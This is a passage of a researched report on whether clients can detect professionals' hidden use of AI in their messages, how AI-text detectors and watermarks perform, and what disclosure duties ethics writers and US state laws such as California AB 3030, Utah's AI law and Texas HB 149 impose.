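Surveys may also measure something different from what clients complain about. The Duke team asked about satisfaction with an exchange. Hope thought her therapist's message was kind, and Clarke was at first pleased with the long email from hers. Both might have rated the text highly, but they complained about their therapists. Similarly, in Long's experiment, readers' opinion of the sender suffered most when they learned about the AI late.

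The purpose of the message matters too. A patient who asks for a refill wants the right tablets, and a doctor's use of AI needn't make the reply worse. A condolence message has little practical content, so its value depends on whether the sender means it. The Duke researchers varied the medical seriousness of their topics but not how personal the messages were, so they could easily have missed this difference.

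A client who learns that a therapist used AI to write one email may also reread a year of earlier ones and wonder which of them the therapist wrote. The members of the Duke committee had no earlier correspondence with "Dr. T." to reconsider. An experiment could reproduce this reaction only by hiding AI use from real therapy clients for months and then telling them, which few ethics committees would allow.

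## Can clients or software tell that AI was used?

Most people can't reliably tell AI writing from human writing, especially when the professional has edited it. The best AI detectors do much better on longer passages, but they give a client only a probability that AI was used. An employer can often determine from its computer records whether a message began as an AI draft, but clients don't normally see those records.

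### Can people recognise AI's writing?

Experiments give little support to some freelancers' belief that clients can already tell when they have used AI. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, asked 4,600 people whether a person or an AI had written self-descriptions like those in job, dating and Airbnb profiles. In the three main experiments, participants were right 50 to 52 percent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Paying them for correct answers or giving them immediate feedback made almost no difference.

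The participants relied on shared cues, many of which were misleading. They took grammatical problems as a sign of AI, although texts with such problems were more often human. They also thought first-person wording and talk of family suggested a human writer, but AI used both just as much. When the researchers picked out AI texts with the features readers trusted, readers judged 65.7 percent of them to be human, compared with 51.7 percent of the texts people had written.

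Those experiments predate ChatGPT, but newer results are similar. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and found that people mostly performed near chance, and did worse with text than with images or voices. Hatch, Goodman and colleagues (2025), in *When ELIZA meets therapists*, had 830 people read replies from therapists and ChatGPT to invented couples in therapy. They correctly identified 56.1 percent of the therapists' replies and 51.2 percent of ChatGPT's. Professional training may not help much. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed mental health clinicians couldn't tell AI's psychological advice from an expert's.

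Readers are better at spotting AI text when it has an obvious giveaway, such as its length. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, evaluators recognised at least 98.6 percent of a chatbot's answers to questions about medicines. But the chatbot's typical answer was 186 words long, compared with 77 for the physicians', so a doctor could remove much of that clue by shortening the draft.

Experience using AI also helps people detect it. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, had nine people judge articles of up to 1,000 words. The four who rarely or never wrote with AI flagged 57 percent of the AI articles but also about half of the human ones, and they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. The five frequent users caught 93 percent and made few false accusations. Voting together, these five misjudged one of 300 articles. They looked for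 formulaic structure and for words that AI overuses, such as "testament" and "crucial". But this skill can become outdated. One of the five caught only 17 percent of the articles by a newer model.

A client who writes with ChatGPT every day might therefore recognise a long, unedited email as AI-written. Text that a person wrote and AI then altered is harder to recognise. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), readers could barely tell AI-altered posts from the originals, and when in doubt they assumed a human had written them.

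A warning can change that assumption. In a study of 21 women that Ramos reviewed, participants identified their chat partner correctly 85 percent of the time if they knew it might be an AI, and 52 percent if they didn't. Clients of a professional who hides AI use get no such warning. But unlike participants judging strangers' texts, they may have years of earlier messages to compare with a new one.

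### Suspicion on a crisis helpline

Clients can also suspect AI when none was used. *Are you an AI?* examines 75,777 WhatsApp conversations with the Vandrevala Foundation's crisis helpline in India between May 2024 and March 2025. Trained counsellors handled all of them without AI assistance. A language model identified 1,157 conversations, or 1.5 percent, in which the client suspected AI. The share rose from 0.8 percent in June 2024 to 2.6 percent in March 2025.

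In 46.6 percent of cases, the researchers found no clear trigger for the suspicion. Otherwise it followed unanswered questions (17.9 percent), repetitive replies (14.6), impersonal replies (12.5) or long delays (8.5). These figures are rough, because human annotators often disagreed about the trigger. A busy counsellor who handles several chats at once and follows a safety script can show all four kinds of behaviour. Many conversations also opened with messages labelled as automated, which some clients may have thought came from the counsellor.

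In 975 cases, counsellors reassured the suspicious client, typically by saying they were human. Of these clients, 54.8 percent then seemed less suspicious, 27.6 percent moved on and 3.4 percent ended the conversation. In the other 182 cases, the counsellor steered the conversation back to the client's problem without answering. Of these clients, 47.8 percent moved on, 31.3 percent ended the conversation, and the rest kept asking or became hostile.

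Reassurance probably helped, but less than the comparison suggests. In 133 of the 182 cases where the counsellor changed the subject, the client had become suspicious because the counsellor was already failing to answer questions. Those clients had more reason to leave, regardless of what the counsellor said about AI.

The helpline forbids counsellors to use AI without approval during chats, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out secret use by individuals. Clients can't rule it out either, because a counsellor who is pasting in ChatGPT's replies can still truthfully type "I am a real person".

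The rise in suspicion is probably due largely to people's growing familiarity with chatbots. Hidden AI use by other professionals can only add to it, and this harms honest professionals too. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* reports the usual drop in perceived empathy even when readers wrongly believed that a chatbot had written the reply. A counsellor who writes every word herself may therefore seem colder because others have concealed their use of AI.

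### How AI detectors work

An AI detector gives a text a score and flags it if the score passes a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more AI text, so whoever sets it has to decide which mistake is worse.

Some detectors measure perplexity, which is roughly how hard the words are for a language model to predict. A perplexity of 10 means that the next word was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among ten equally likely words. AI text tends to score low because models favour probable words. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) explains that AI text also tends to have low burstiness, meaning that its sentences vary little in length and structure. But a routine sentence such as "please call us if your symptoms get worse" has low perplexity even when a person writes it.

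Other detectors are classifiers, trained on large collections of labelled examples to distinguish human writing from AI writing. Both methods produce only a score, which a client can't check the way they could check a copied passage shown by a plagiarism checker.

As of June 2026, Epoch AI, a research group, had tested three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words. The human passages all predated ChatGPT. Leading models wrote the AI passages from either a basic request or five samples of an author's work to imitate.

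| Detector | Human passages flagged as AI | AI passages missed, basic request | AI passages missed, imitating an author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0% | 18% |

The detectors did impressively well on plain AI text. The last column is closer to professional use, since a doctor or lawyer can easily give a model old letters to imitate. All three detectors missed about a quarter or more of the imitated scientific writing.

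### Short, edited and non-native writing

Messages to clients are often much shorter than 500 words. At a Dutch hospital, the typical reply to a patient was 34 words long when the clinician started from scratch and 54 when the clinician kept a good part of an AI draft (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*).

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested AI detectors on passages of under 50 words. Pangram wrongly flagged at most 2.5 percent of the human-written passages in any genre, and GPTZero at most 3.3 percent. GPTZero missed between 1 and 13 percent of short AI-written product reviews, depending on the model that wrote them, while Pangram missed at most 1.5 percent. Originality.ai did not score some passages because of their length. Jabarian and Imas also ran longer AI texts through StealthGPT,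 a humanizer that rewrites text to evade detection. GPTZero then missed about half or more in most categories, while Pangram caught nearly all of them.

AI editing leaves a different trace from AI writing. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) had three models edit 1,000 human documents in many ways, from correcting grammar to adding detail. They then trained a classifier on 14 measures of style, such as variety of vocabulary. Given one human text and one AI-generated text, the classifier would rate the AI text as more likely to be AI 97 percent of the time. With AI-edited texts, it would do so 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. EditLens, a detector designed for edited text, did much better, catching 91 percent of the edited texts while falsely flagging 5 percent of the human ones.

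Even light AI editing can therefore put a human author under suspicion. In *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025), GPT-4o, used as a detector, was 99.2 percent accurate on untouched human articles. Its accuracy fell to 87 percent when another model had polished a quarter of the text. With portal drafts, AI usually writes and a person edits, which Shan and colleagues did not test.

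People writing in a second language also risk being falsely flagged. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 freely available detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native English speakers. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the detectors' false alarm rates ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Professional human editing made some detectors more likely to flag the same manuscript and others less likely, which suggests that they were responding partly to style. The study included no commercial detectors, so it doesn't contradict Epoch AI's low rates. But a client who picks a free detector at random could get a worthless result.

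Chambers and Kelley found a smaller bias against posts from autism forums. A detector from 2019 flagged 1.9 percent of them, compared with 1.5 percent of posts from general forums. They also mention an autistic professor who had been falsely accused of using AI to write emails.

### What does a flag prove?

A client who gets a flag wants to know how likely it is that AI wrote the message. The answer depends on the detector's error rates and on how common AI messages were to begin with, called the base rate. Suppose a detector catches 80 percent of AI-written messages and falsely flags 1 percent of human ones:

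| Out of 1,000 messages | If one in ten is AI-written | If one in a hundred is AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written messages | 100 | 10 |
| AI-written messages flagged | 80 | 8 |
| Human messages flagged | 9 | About 10 |
| Chance that a flag is right | About 90% | About 45% |

The chance that a flag is right is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of messages that involve AI, *d* is the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* is the share of other messages it flags by mistake. With EditLens's figures of 91 percent for *d* and 5 percent for *f*, about two thirds of flags would be right if one message in ten were AI-edited.

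The client doesn't know the base rate, which here is the share of her therapist's messages that AI wrote. Surveys suggest that about half of therapists have used AI at work, but they don't give that share. Checking more messages also raises the chance of a false flag. If a therapist wrote 50 messages without AI, and the detector wrongly flags 1 percent of such messages with independent errors, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40 percent.

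A detector also analyzes only the finished text. It can't reveal that a therapist pasted a client's email into a chatbot for advice and then wrote her own reply, or that a therapist spoke a chatbot's suggestion aloud, as Declan's therapist did.

### Watermarks and provenance records

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that an AI company builds into its model's output. In one common design, a secret key divides the possible next words into favoured and unfavoured halves at every step, and the model chooses more often from the favoured half. Readers don't notice this, but anyone with the key can check for the pattern by counting the favoured words.

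Suppose 70 percent of the words in a watermarked text are favoured, against about 50 percent in human writing. A 200-word watermarked letter would contain 140 favoured words, while a human letter of that length would average 100. Fewer than one in ten million human letters would have at least 140 by chance. But a 30-word watermarked message would have only 21, and about one in 50 human messages would have at least that many.

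Editing weakens the pattern too. If a doctor replaces half the words in the 200-word letter, the count falls to about 120. About one in 350 letters written by people would also reach that count. Asking a second model to reword the letter could erase the pattern.

Watermarks also need the AI company's cooperation, as Russell and colleagues point out, and a professional can choose a model that doesn't use them. According to Chambers and Kelley, OpenAI held back new detection tools because it worried about stigmatising people who rely on AI to improve their writing, including non-native English speakers.

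A provenance record is information attached to a file about which software created or changed it, often with a digital signature that exposes tampering. It can work well for a photograph or document that stays in its original file, but most messages don't stay in one. When a therapist copies a paragraph from a chatbot into an email, the record isn't copied with it. A watermark can survive copying because it is in the words themselves.

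### Records inside the workplace

When a hospital provides an AI drafting tool, its system can store each draft, the message the clinician sent and an audit log, which is an automatic record of who did what and when. The hospital can then compare the draft with the message to see which parts the clinician kept, instead of guessing from the writing style.

Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues compared 919 replies by 100 Dutch clinicians with the AI drafts. The clinicians started from the draft in 58 percent of cases, but often changed it heavily. Only 227 of these 529 replies had at least a 10 percent match with the draft by one measure of matching words. In the other 302, the typical overlap was still 58 percent by a different measure. A hospital that wanted to label only messages with substantial AI wording would therefore have to choose its measure carefully.

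Logs can also document AI use that leaves no trace in any message. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analyses the logs of 75 professionals in New York, who used AI-drafted replies 19.4 percent of the time. The system drafted a reply to every incoming message, including the 80 percent that received no reply. The patients who sent those messages could not have used a detector to find out that AI had processed them, because they had no reply to test. NYU Langone took part in the research, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. It was one of the health systems that acknowledged in 2024 that they did not tell patients about the drafts.

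Similar records exist for ambient scribes. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians left 143 of 960 notes (14.9 percent) unedited. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9 to 69.3 percent across physicians. An unedited note may have been accurate, but a manager could check whether a physician who changes almost nothing is reading the notes. The vendor's editing figures covered only about an eighth of the 7,545 notes in the study, so even an employer may have an incomplete record.

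Logs cover only the tools an employer provides. If a doctor drafts a reply with a chatbot on her own phone and pastes it into the portal, the hospital's log may show a message written from scratch. A therapist in private practice usually has no employer to keep a log, and she can delete the account containing the chatbot history that would show her client whether she used AI.

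## Do professionals owe it to clients to say that they use AI?

Clients can seldom detect a professional's use of AI, so most will learn of it only if the professional tells them. Most of the published debate about whether professionals have a duty to tell clients concerns doctors. The case for telling is strong when clients will assume the professional personally wrote what AI wrote, when their private information goes to an outside company, or when they could make good use of the knowledge. The case is much weaker when the software only helps the professional think.

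### Arguments for a duty

A patient can't properly agree to a treatment without knowing its important risks. Kiener (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in medicine and the disclosure of risks*, applies this to "black box" AI, whose reasoning nobody can follow. The risks include cyberattacks, systematic bias and a mismatch between the AI's assumptions and the patient's situation, for example if a tool assumes that every patient has someone at home to look after her. Kiener argues that a doctor who doesn't disclose such risks can invalidate the patient's consent or break a more general duty to warn her.

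Many patients say they want to be told when AI is used in their care. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) cites surveys in which 60 percent of American adults said they would be uncomfortable with their physician relying on AI, and 63 percent said it was "very true" that they would want to be notified.

A message can also mislead a client even if every sentence in it is true. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, notes that patients expect messages from their healthcare team to reflect human judgment. Sending AI drafts under a clinician's own name could therefore deceive them. The argument is strongest for messages whose value lies in personal attention. Hope's therapist never claimed to have written the condolence message without help, but people who receive condolences normally assume that the sender chose the words.

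Answering honestly when a client asks about AI is not enough to keep clients informed. Pruski (2024) points out in *AI-Enhanced Healthcare* that a patient who dislikes AI may never imagine that her doctor uses it, and so never ask.

Privacy is a separate reason to tell clients. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* (2026) argues that patients have strong claims over who receives their health information, but less clearly established claims over the tools a clinician uses to reason. A patient who objects to her words being sent to an outside company therefore has a better case than one who dislikes language models. The privacy argument applies even if the client reads nothing written by AI, as when Declan's therapist typed his remarks into ChatGPT. It is much weaker if the software runs only on the clinic's own computers.

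Clients also have an interest in knowing what they are paying for. Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a hospital that adopts AI to save money, even though the AI makes care no better or even slightly worse. He compares this with insurers paying doctors to limit treatment, which the American Medical Association, in its ethics guidance, has told doctors to disclose. Cohen admits that courts have rarely accepted legal claims of this kind.

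The same reasoning applies to the lawyer who charges a flat $700 for a lease memo that takes an hour, while the client believes it takes five. The lawyer profits from her mistake, but he could easily correct it by telling her how long the work takes, without mentioning AI. Fair dealing therefore supports honesty about time and cost more directly than it supports a duty to disclose AI use.

### Hatherley's case against a duty

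In *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, the philosopher Hatherley (2024) rejects four arguments for such a duty. He is answering writers such as Frank Ursin and colleagues, who wrote that failing to disclose "may amount to a form of deceit". Hatherley asks only whether clinicians do something wrong by saying nothing, not whether telling patients would be better. His argument covers only systems that help clinicians make decisions and that don't continue learning after regulators approve them, so it doesn't apply to portal drafts or recordings.

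Hatherley thinks Kiener and others exaggerate the danger of cyberattacks on medical AI. He argues that people who feed it false data would mostly be after insurance money, and that nobody expects doctors to warn patients about ransomware, which has shut down operating theatres. If a tool is unreliable, he thinks the hospital should restrict it or stop using it instead of asking patients to accept the risk. He also notes that doctors don't tell patients about their own biases.

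Kiener argues that bias in AI is more dangerous than human bias because the AI's reasoning is hidden and users become less vigilant. Hatherley answers that experts also tend to distrust algorithms, so they may be more likely to act on their own biases than on a machine's. But most of the doctors in the simulation with flawed portal drafts missed the errors, which is evidence against Hatherley's argument, at least for drafting tools.

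His point about unreliable tools is stronger. In *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) agree that a patient's consent can't make a poor tool acceptable, because patients can't assess or fix it. But they think consent still has a role once a tool has proved safe and effective, if the patient has a real choice about using it. For example, a patient can decide whether to talk to a screening chatbot before a therapy appointment, but usually can't opt out of an automatic alert that warns hospital staff of sepsis.

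Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue that patients have a right to refuse AI in their diagnosis or treatment planning because of rational concerns about the future, such as a few companies monopolising diagnosis. Patients can't exercise this right if they don't know AI is being used. Hatherley replies that the right is far too broad. People have long had rational concerns about managed care, in which insurers control treatment and costs, but patients have no right to demand care without it. Hatherley adds that a hospital can't be expected to keep a second set of X-ray machines that work without machine learning. Pruski compares refusing AI to asking a laboratory to analyse a blood sample by hand.

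These objections concern refusal, but patients may value knowing about AI even if they can't refuse it. Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026), in *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, surveyed 21 members of hospital advisory councils. On a five-point scale, members' average agreement was 4.48 for informing all patients about AI in their care, but only 3.33 for letting patients opt out. The group was small, mostly white and highly educated. Refusal is also much easier to accommodate for messages than for X-rays, because a doctor can write the reply herself.

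**Relevance to the decision.** Jessica Findley and colleagues argue that doctors should disclose their use of AI if knowing about it would change the decisions of a substantial number of patients. Hatherley replies that doctors also draw on half-remembered lectures, journal articles and their last 30 patients without mentioning them, a list he borrows from Cohen. He also argues that patients' reactions can't settle what doctors owe them. In a homophobic society, many patients might reject a gay doctor, but the doctor would have no duty to reveal his sexuality. Hatherley adds that there was no evidence that people avoid doctors who use algorithms, and that avoiding them would be irrational if the algorithms perform well.

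Reis and colleagues later found, in their advertising experiment, that people were less willing to book an appointment with a doctor who mentioned AI. Stein and colleagues also reject the comparison with a doctor's ordinary sources. They argue that AI is harder to explain, has less consistent evidence of benefit, usually prompts an action instead of just providing information, and mostly appears without the clinician asking for it. They claim that patients' stated wish to know outweighs hypothetical worries about telling them.

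That last claim doesn't answer Hatherley's example of the gay doctor, which shows that a preference alone can't create a duty to disclose. A better answer is that a doctor's sexuality has no bearing on the care, whereas her judgment is part of what the patient came for. The charge of irrationality is also hard to extend to personal messages, because someone who wants sympathy from her therapist rather than from software isn't making a mistake about accuracy.

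**Autonomy.** AI tools can favour some values over others. IBM's Watson for Oncology, for example, prioritised treatments likely to prolong life over those most likely to preserve its quality. Some writers also worry that a doctor using an opaque tool could explain a diagnosis only by saying that the AI had suggested it. Hatherley replies that textbooks contain value judgments too, and that a doctor who knows a tool's priorities can still discuss the options with the patient. Disclosure wouldn't make an opaque tool easier to explain. But Hatherley assumes that the doctor knows the tool's priorities, and Pruski notes that clinicians may not fully understand the technologies they use.

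Hatherley also fears that hospitals and developers will use disclosure to escape blame by saying they told the patient. This is a good reason to hold them responsible whatever they disclosed, but a weak reason not to tell patients. His case against a duty to disclose is persuasive when a doctor weighs an algorithm's advice along with other evidence. It gives little support to sending a chatbot's condolence message without disclosing it, or to secretly recording a therapy session.

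### Ordinary tools and too many notices

Professionals don't announce every tool they use. A bioinformatician in the focus-group study *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked whether surgeons should need permission to use a particular type of suture. The same participant wondered whether a doctor on call at night should have to disclose looking something up, and worried about the patient whose doctor fails to look it up.

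Patients disagree about this too. One patient in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) compared the physician to a plumber, whose choice of tools didn't matter to the customer. Another wanted to know if AI had influenced the physician's opinion.

Notices also take up clients' time and attention. Cohen argues that telling patients too much makes it harder for them to distinguish serious risks from trivial ones. A vague sentence about machine learning would do little more than meet a formal requirement, while a real explanation might take a long time. He considers having doctors ask patients whether they want to know how a recommendation was reached, but doubts that people can decide this before they know what the information is. Notices can also do harm if they alarm patients into rejecting good advice.

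These are strong objections to telling clients about every use of AI, but weaker objections to telling them, in one clear sentence, about a use they would care about.

Another objection is that professionals remain responsible for their work whether or not they mention AI. The physicians Mansi and colleagues interviewed expected to take the blame for AI's mistakes. But this responsibility mainly helps clients who have been harmed and can trace the cause. It doesn't help a client decide beforehand what to confide, and it offers little to someone like Hope, whose complaint wasn't about an error.

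### Is AI like a human assistant?

Lawyers sign letters that junior colleagues drafted, and doctors' secretaries write to patients. If clients don't need to be told about these helpers, perhaps they don't need to be told about AI either.

Cohen tests a version of this comparison with court cases about substitute surgeons. In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), a New Jersey court found a breach of informed consent when someone other than the agreed surgeon operated. Cohen then imagines a patient who visits Dr. House, a famous diagnostician, and receives a diagnosis that a junior colleague secretly made. He thinks that the more automatically a doctor adopts an AI's recommendation, the more the AI resembles the junior colleague. By the same reasoning, AI is a substitute when a doctor sends its draft of a portal message unread, and an aid when the doctor works through the problem and rewrites the draft.

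Using AI for legal work is often similar to having a junior associate write a draft. Business clients in particular know that law firms employ junior lawyers, and they rely on the partner who signs the letter to check it. But the associate has a professional duty to keep the client's secrets, while an AI company may have only the duties in its contract. The associate can also explain why she chose an argument, and she usually appears on an hourly bill, where the client may see no sign of an AI tool.

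People accept help with routine correspondence more readily than with expressions of personal feeling, whether the helper is a person or a program. Few patients mind if a secretary writes to confirm an appointment, and they have little more reason to mind if AI does it. But Hope might have been just as hurt to learn that a secretary had written her therapist's condolences.

Readers can usually recognize a form letter. A letter that begins "Dear parent" and describes the school's attendance policy doesn't suggest that the teacher has thought about a particular child. An AI draft can mention the child's name, her missed days and her father's worries, so it looks like individual attention even though it takes about as little effort as a form letter.

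Clients' expectations may change. Pruski predicts that asking for specific consent to AI will seem bizarre once AI is a normal part of care, but for now he thinks it prudent to tell patients when AI plays a substantial role. Cohen points out that whether patients care about AI depends partly on how common they think it is, which depends partly on whether doctors tell them. So if clients don't expect AI because professionals hide it, professionals can't justify hiding it by saying that everyone expects it.

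### Mello, Char and Xu's middle position

In a 2025 JAMA article, the Stanford researchers Mello, Char and Xu proposed deciding tool by tool what to tell patients about AI. They considered only tools that a human oversees. The Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care* summarises their warning that disclosing every tool would be impractical and could overwhelm patients and erode trust.

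In *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, Mello explains a framework based on two questions. The first is how great the risk of physical harm is, given the tool itself, the likelihood that its errors will reach patients and how serious the harm could be. The second is whether a patient who is told about the tool has a meaningful opportunity to act on the information, either by opting out or by changing her behaviour in her own interests. Depending on the answers, the hospital should ask the patient's permission, tell her about the tool, or do neither.

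The framework gives different results for a grammar check, a drafted test-result message and live prompts in therapy.

A doctor who uses software to correct the spelling and punctuation in a letter she wrote needn't tell the patient, because the risk of harm is tiny and the patient could do almost nothing with the information. If the software sends the letter to an outside company, however, she has to consider confidentiality separately.

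Suppose a doctor approves an AI-drafted message telling a woman that her slightly abnormal thyroid result needs no action. The draft doesn't account for the fact that she is trying to become pregnant, which could change the advice, and the doctor hasn't considered it either. Doctors often miss omissions in AI drafts. The doctor should tell her that AI drafted the message, so that she can ask whether the doctor took her plans into account. Asking permission for every message would probably add little, though the clinic could let patients opt out of AI drafts.

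Some software listens to a therapy session and suggests what the therapist should say next. A bad suggestion could be dangerous if the client is suicidal. Knowing about the software also gives a client a great deal of control, because she can refuse it or decide not to mention something private, such as her sister's affair. The therapist should therefore ask permission before the session begins. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Therapeutic Relationship* (2025) wanted the patient and provider to have "an agreed-upon way" of using such a tool.

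The framework fits condolence messages less well. The message Hope received posed little risk of physical harm, and if she had known about the AI, it isn't obvious what she could have done except perhaps look for comfort elsewhere. Under a strict reading, her therapist might therefore not have to tell her. Stein and colleagues avoid this result by giving weight to the value some patients place on simply knowing. A version for therapists, lawyers and teachers could add a question about whether the client would take the words as the professional's own thought or feeling.

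### What if telling clients lowers their trust?

Disclosing AI use usually lowers trust or satisfaction somewhat, so a professional may be tempted to keep quiet to protect the relationship. Whether protecting the relationship is a good reason to keep quiet depends on why trust matters.

Cohen describes two ways in which trust can justify informed consent. The first is that patients may avoid medical care in future if they can't rely on doctors to respect their wishes. The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö gives the example of a Jehovah's Witness who stays away from doctors for fear of receiving a blood transfusion. Cohen doubts that hidden AI would frighten many people away like this. The second is that a doctor honours the trust a patient has already given by being open with her. A fall in satisfaction scores is relevant to the first justification but doesn't weaken the second.

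According to Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, Hatherley once argued that a patient's trust obliges a clinician to do what the patient has entrusted her to do. That view seems to support disclosure when a client relies on the professional's personal attention and AI has largely replaced it.

Clients can also trust a professional who doesn't deserve it. Suppose one doctor checks every AI draft against the patient's chart, and another sends the drafts unread. Their patients trust both doctors equally because they don't know about the AI, but only the first deserves it. If both doctors explained how they use AI, the second would lose trust for a good reason, and her patients would be better off knowing.

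The first doctor might unfairly lose trust too. DataEthics' *Do Patients Need to Know When AI Is Part of Their Treatment* offers the hope that giving patients relevant information could counteract misplaced distrust of reliable systems. The evidence for this is mixed. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, trust fell even when people said that a human had reviewed the AI's work. In the ultrasound experiment, however, people who imagined being the patient rated a technician's expertise more highly when AI visibly monitored him.

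A client who unfairly loses trust in a professional may also suffer, for example by ignoring sound advice. Pruski adds that some patients may know their dislike of AI is partly irrational and prefer not to hear about it. But he thinks doctors should withhold information for a patient's own good only in exceptional cases, and Stein and colleagues consider a general policy of doing so too paternalistic.

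Professionals already have to share information that damages trust. Under the American Bar Association's Opinion 481, a lawyer must tell a current client about a material error, even if the client may take it badly. A therapist who expects a client to be upset about AI can choose a good moment to disclose it and explain what she checks herself. She could also avoid the need to disclose by writing the message without AI.

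## What do laws and health-profession codes require professionals to tell clients?

Few laws require a doctor to tell a patient that AI drafted a message if a clinician approved it before sending, though Texas may be an exception. American states have been stricter about AI that talks to clients by itself and AI that records therapy sessions. Several states now allow such recording only with the client's consent. These laws mostly apply to health professionals. Lawyers rely mainly on bar guidance, and teachers on their employers' policies.

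Congress had passed no significant law on AI in health care by May 2026, according to *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026), so a patient's rights depend largely on where she lives.

### California's disclaimer and its exemption

California's AB 3030 took effect on January 1, 2025. The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) requires health facilities such as hospitals, clinics and physicians' offices to tell patients when they use generative AI to produce a written or spoken message about a patient's health. Appointment reminders and bills are exempt.

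The message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and clear instructions for contacting a person. The disclaimer must appear at the beginning of a letter or email and throughout an online chat or video. In an audio message, the patient must hear it at the start and the end.

None of this applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message. This human-review exemption covers most portal drafts, because a clinician normally opens the draft before sending it. The reviewer could be a nurse instead of the doctor whose name appears on the message. A message checked only by an unlicensed receptionist still needs the disclaimer.

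The law defines the offices it covers as those run by physicians, so a psychologist in solo practice seems to fall outside it. If so, she could send a client an AI-written condolence message, like the one Hope received, without breaking this law.

According to *California AB 3030* (Wrigley, 2024), a licensed facility can be fined up to $25,000 for each violation of the law. Physicians who break it answer to their medical board.

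An amendment added the exemption to the bill in June 2024, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2024). The analysis also describes a different rule, under which a reviewed message would carry a label saying that AI generated it and a human reviewed it. That rule may be left over from an earlier version of the bill, and it isn't in the final law. UC San Diego Health's voluntary label gives patients much the same information.

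### Utah's duty to identify a chatbot

Utah's 2024 AI law required people in state-licensed occupations, such as psychologists and nurses, to disclose when a client was interacting with generative AI. A 2025 amendment narrowed the duty to high-risk interactions and cases where someone asks, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check* explains. Another amendment extended the law until July 2027.

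Under the Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an interaction is high-risk if the AI collects sensitive information, such as health data, or gives personal advice, such as medical, mental health, legal or financial advice, that someone could reasonably rely on for a significant decision. The professional must disclose the AI at the start of a spoken high-risk interaction and in writing before a written one begins. Outside licensed occupations, a business that uses AI to deal with a consumer has to say so only if the consumer clearly asks whether they are dealing with a human or AI.

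The duty for licensed occupations covers only those that Utah's Department of Commerce regulates. It probably doesn't cover lawyers or schoolteachers, because other bodies license them, even though the list of high-risk uses includes legal advice.

The state can't bring a case over a missing disclosure if the AI clearly identifies itself as AI at the start of the interaction and throughout it. Otherwise, the fine is up to $2,500 per violation, and a court can order a business to give up money it made by breaking the law.

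The law's definition of generative AI has an effect similar to a human-review exemption, though the law doesn't explicitly include one. To meet the definition, a system must simulate conversation with a consumer and produce its output "with limited or no human oversight". A clinic's chatbot that answers questions about symptoms without staff oversight fits this definition, but a tool that drafts text for a doctor to review probably doesn't.

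### Texas's two disclosure laws

Neither of the two relevant Texas laws has a human-review exemption. HB 149, in force since January 1, 2026, applies when a provider uses AI "in relation to health care service or treatment". The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) requires the provider to tell the patient about this use no later than the day the service or treatment begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. The notice must be clear, conspicuous and in plain language.

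It is unclear which uses of AI require this notice. The trigger is broad, but the notice is the one that Texas agencies must give when a consumer is "interacting with" an AI system. The Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* describes the duty as covering treatment in which the patient interacts with AI. According to Arnall Golden Gregory's *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients*, a law firm's summary, the law could affect virtually any AI used in care. A doctor would have to disclose a drafting tool that the patient never uses under the second reading, but not under the first.

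Even under the broader reading, patients might not learn much. The law lets providers give the notice through a link to a separate web page, and the only deadline it sets is the start of treatment. A patient could skip the link at her first appointment and then receive AI-drafted messages for years.

Only the attorney general can enforce HB 149 in court, so patients can't sue under it. The attorney general must first give the provider 60 days to fix the problem. After that, penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the provider could have fixed, and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one that can't be fixed.

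The other law, SB 1188, has applied since September 2025 to practitioners who use AI for diagnosis, including recommendations on treatment based on a patient's record. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188* requires them to review all records created with AI and to disclose the AI use to their patients. In California, by contrast, review removes the duty to tell the patient. SB 1188 doesn't specify when to tell patients or in what words. Its penalties reach $5,000 for a negligent violation, $25,000 for a deliberate one, and $250,000 if the provider knowingly used protected health information for financial gain.

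### Illinois's limits on therapists

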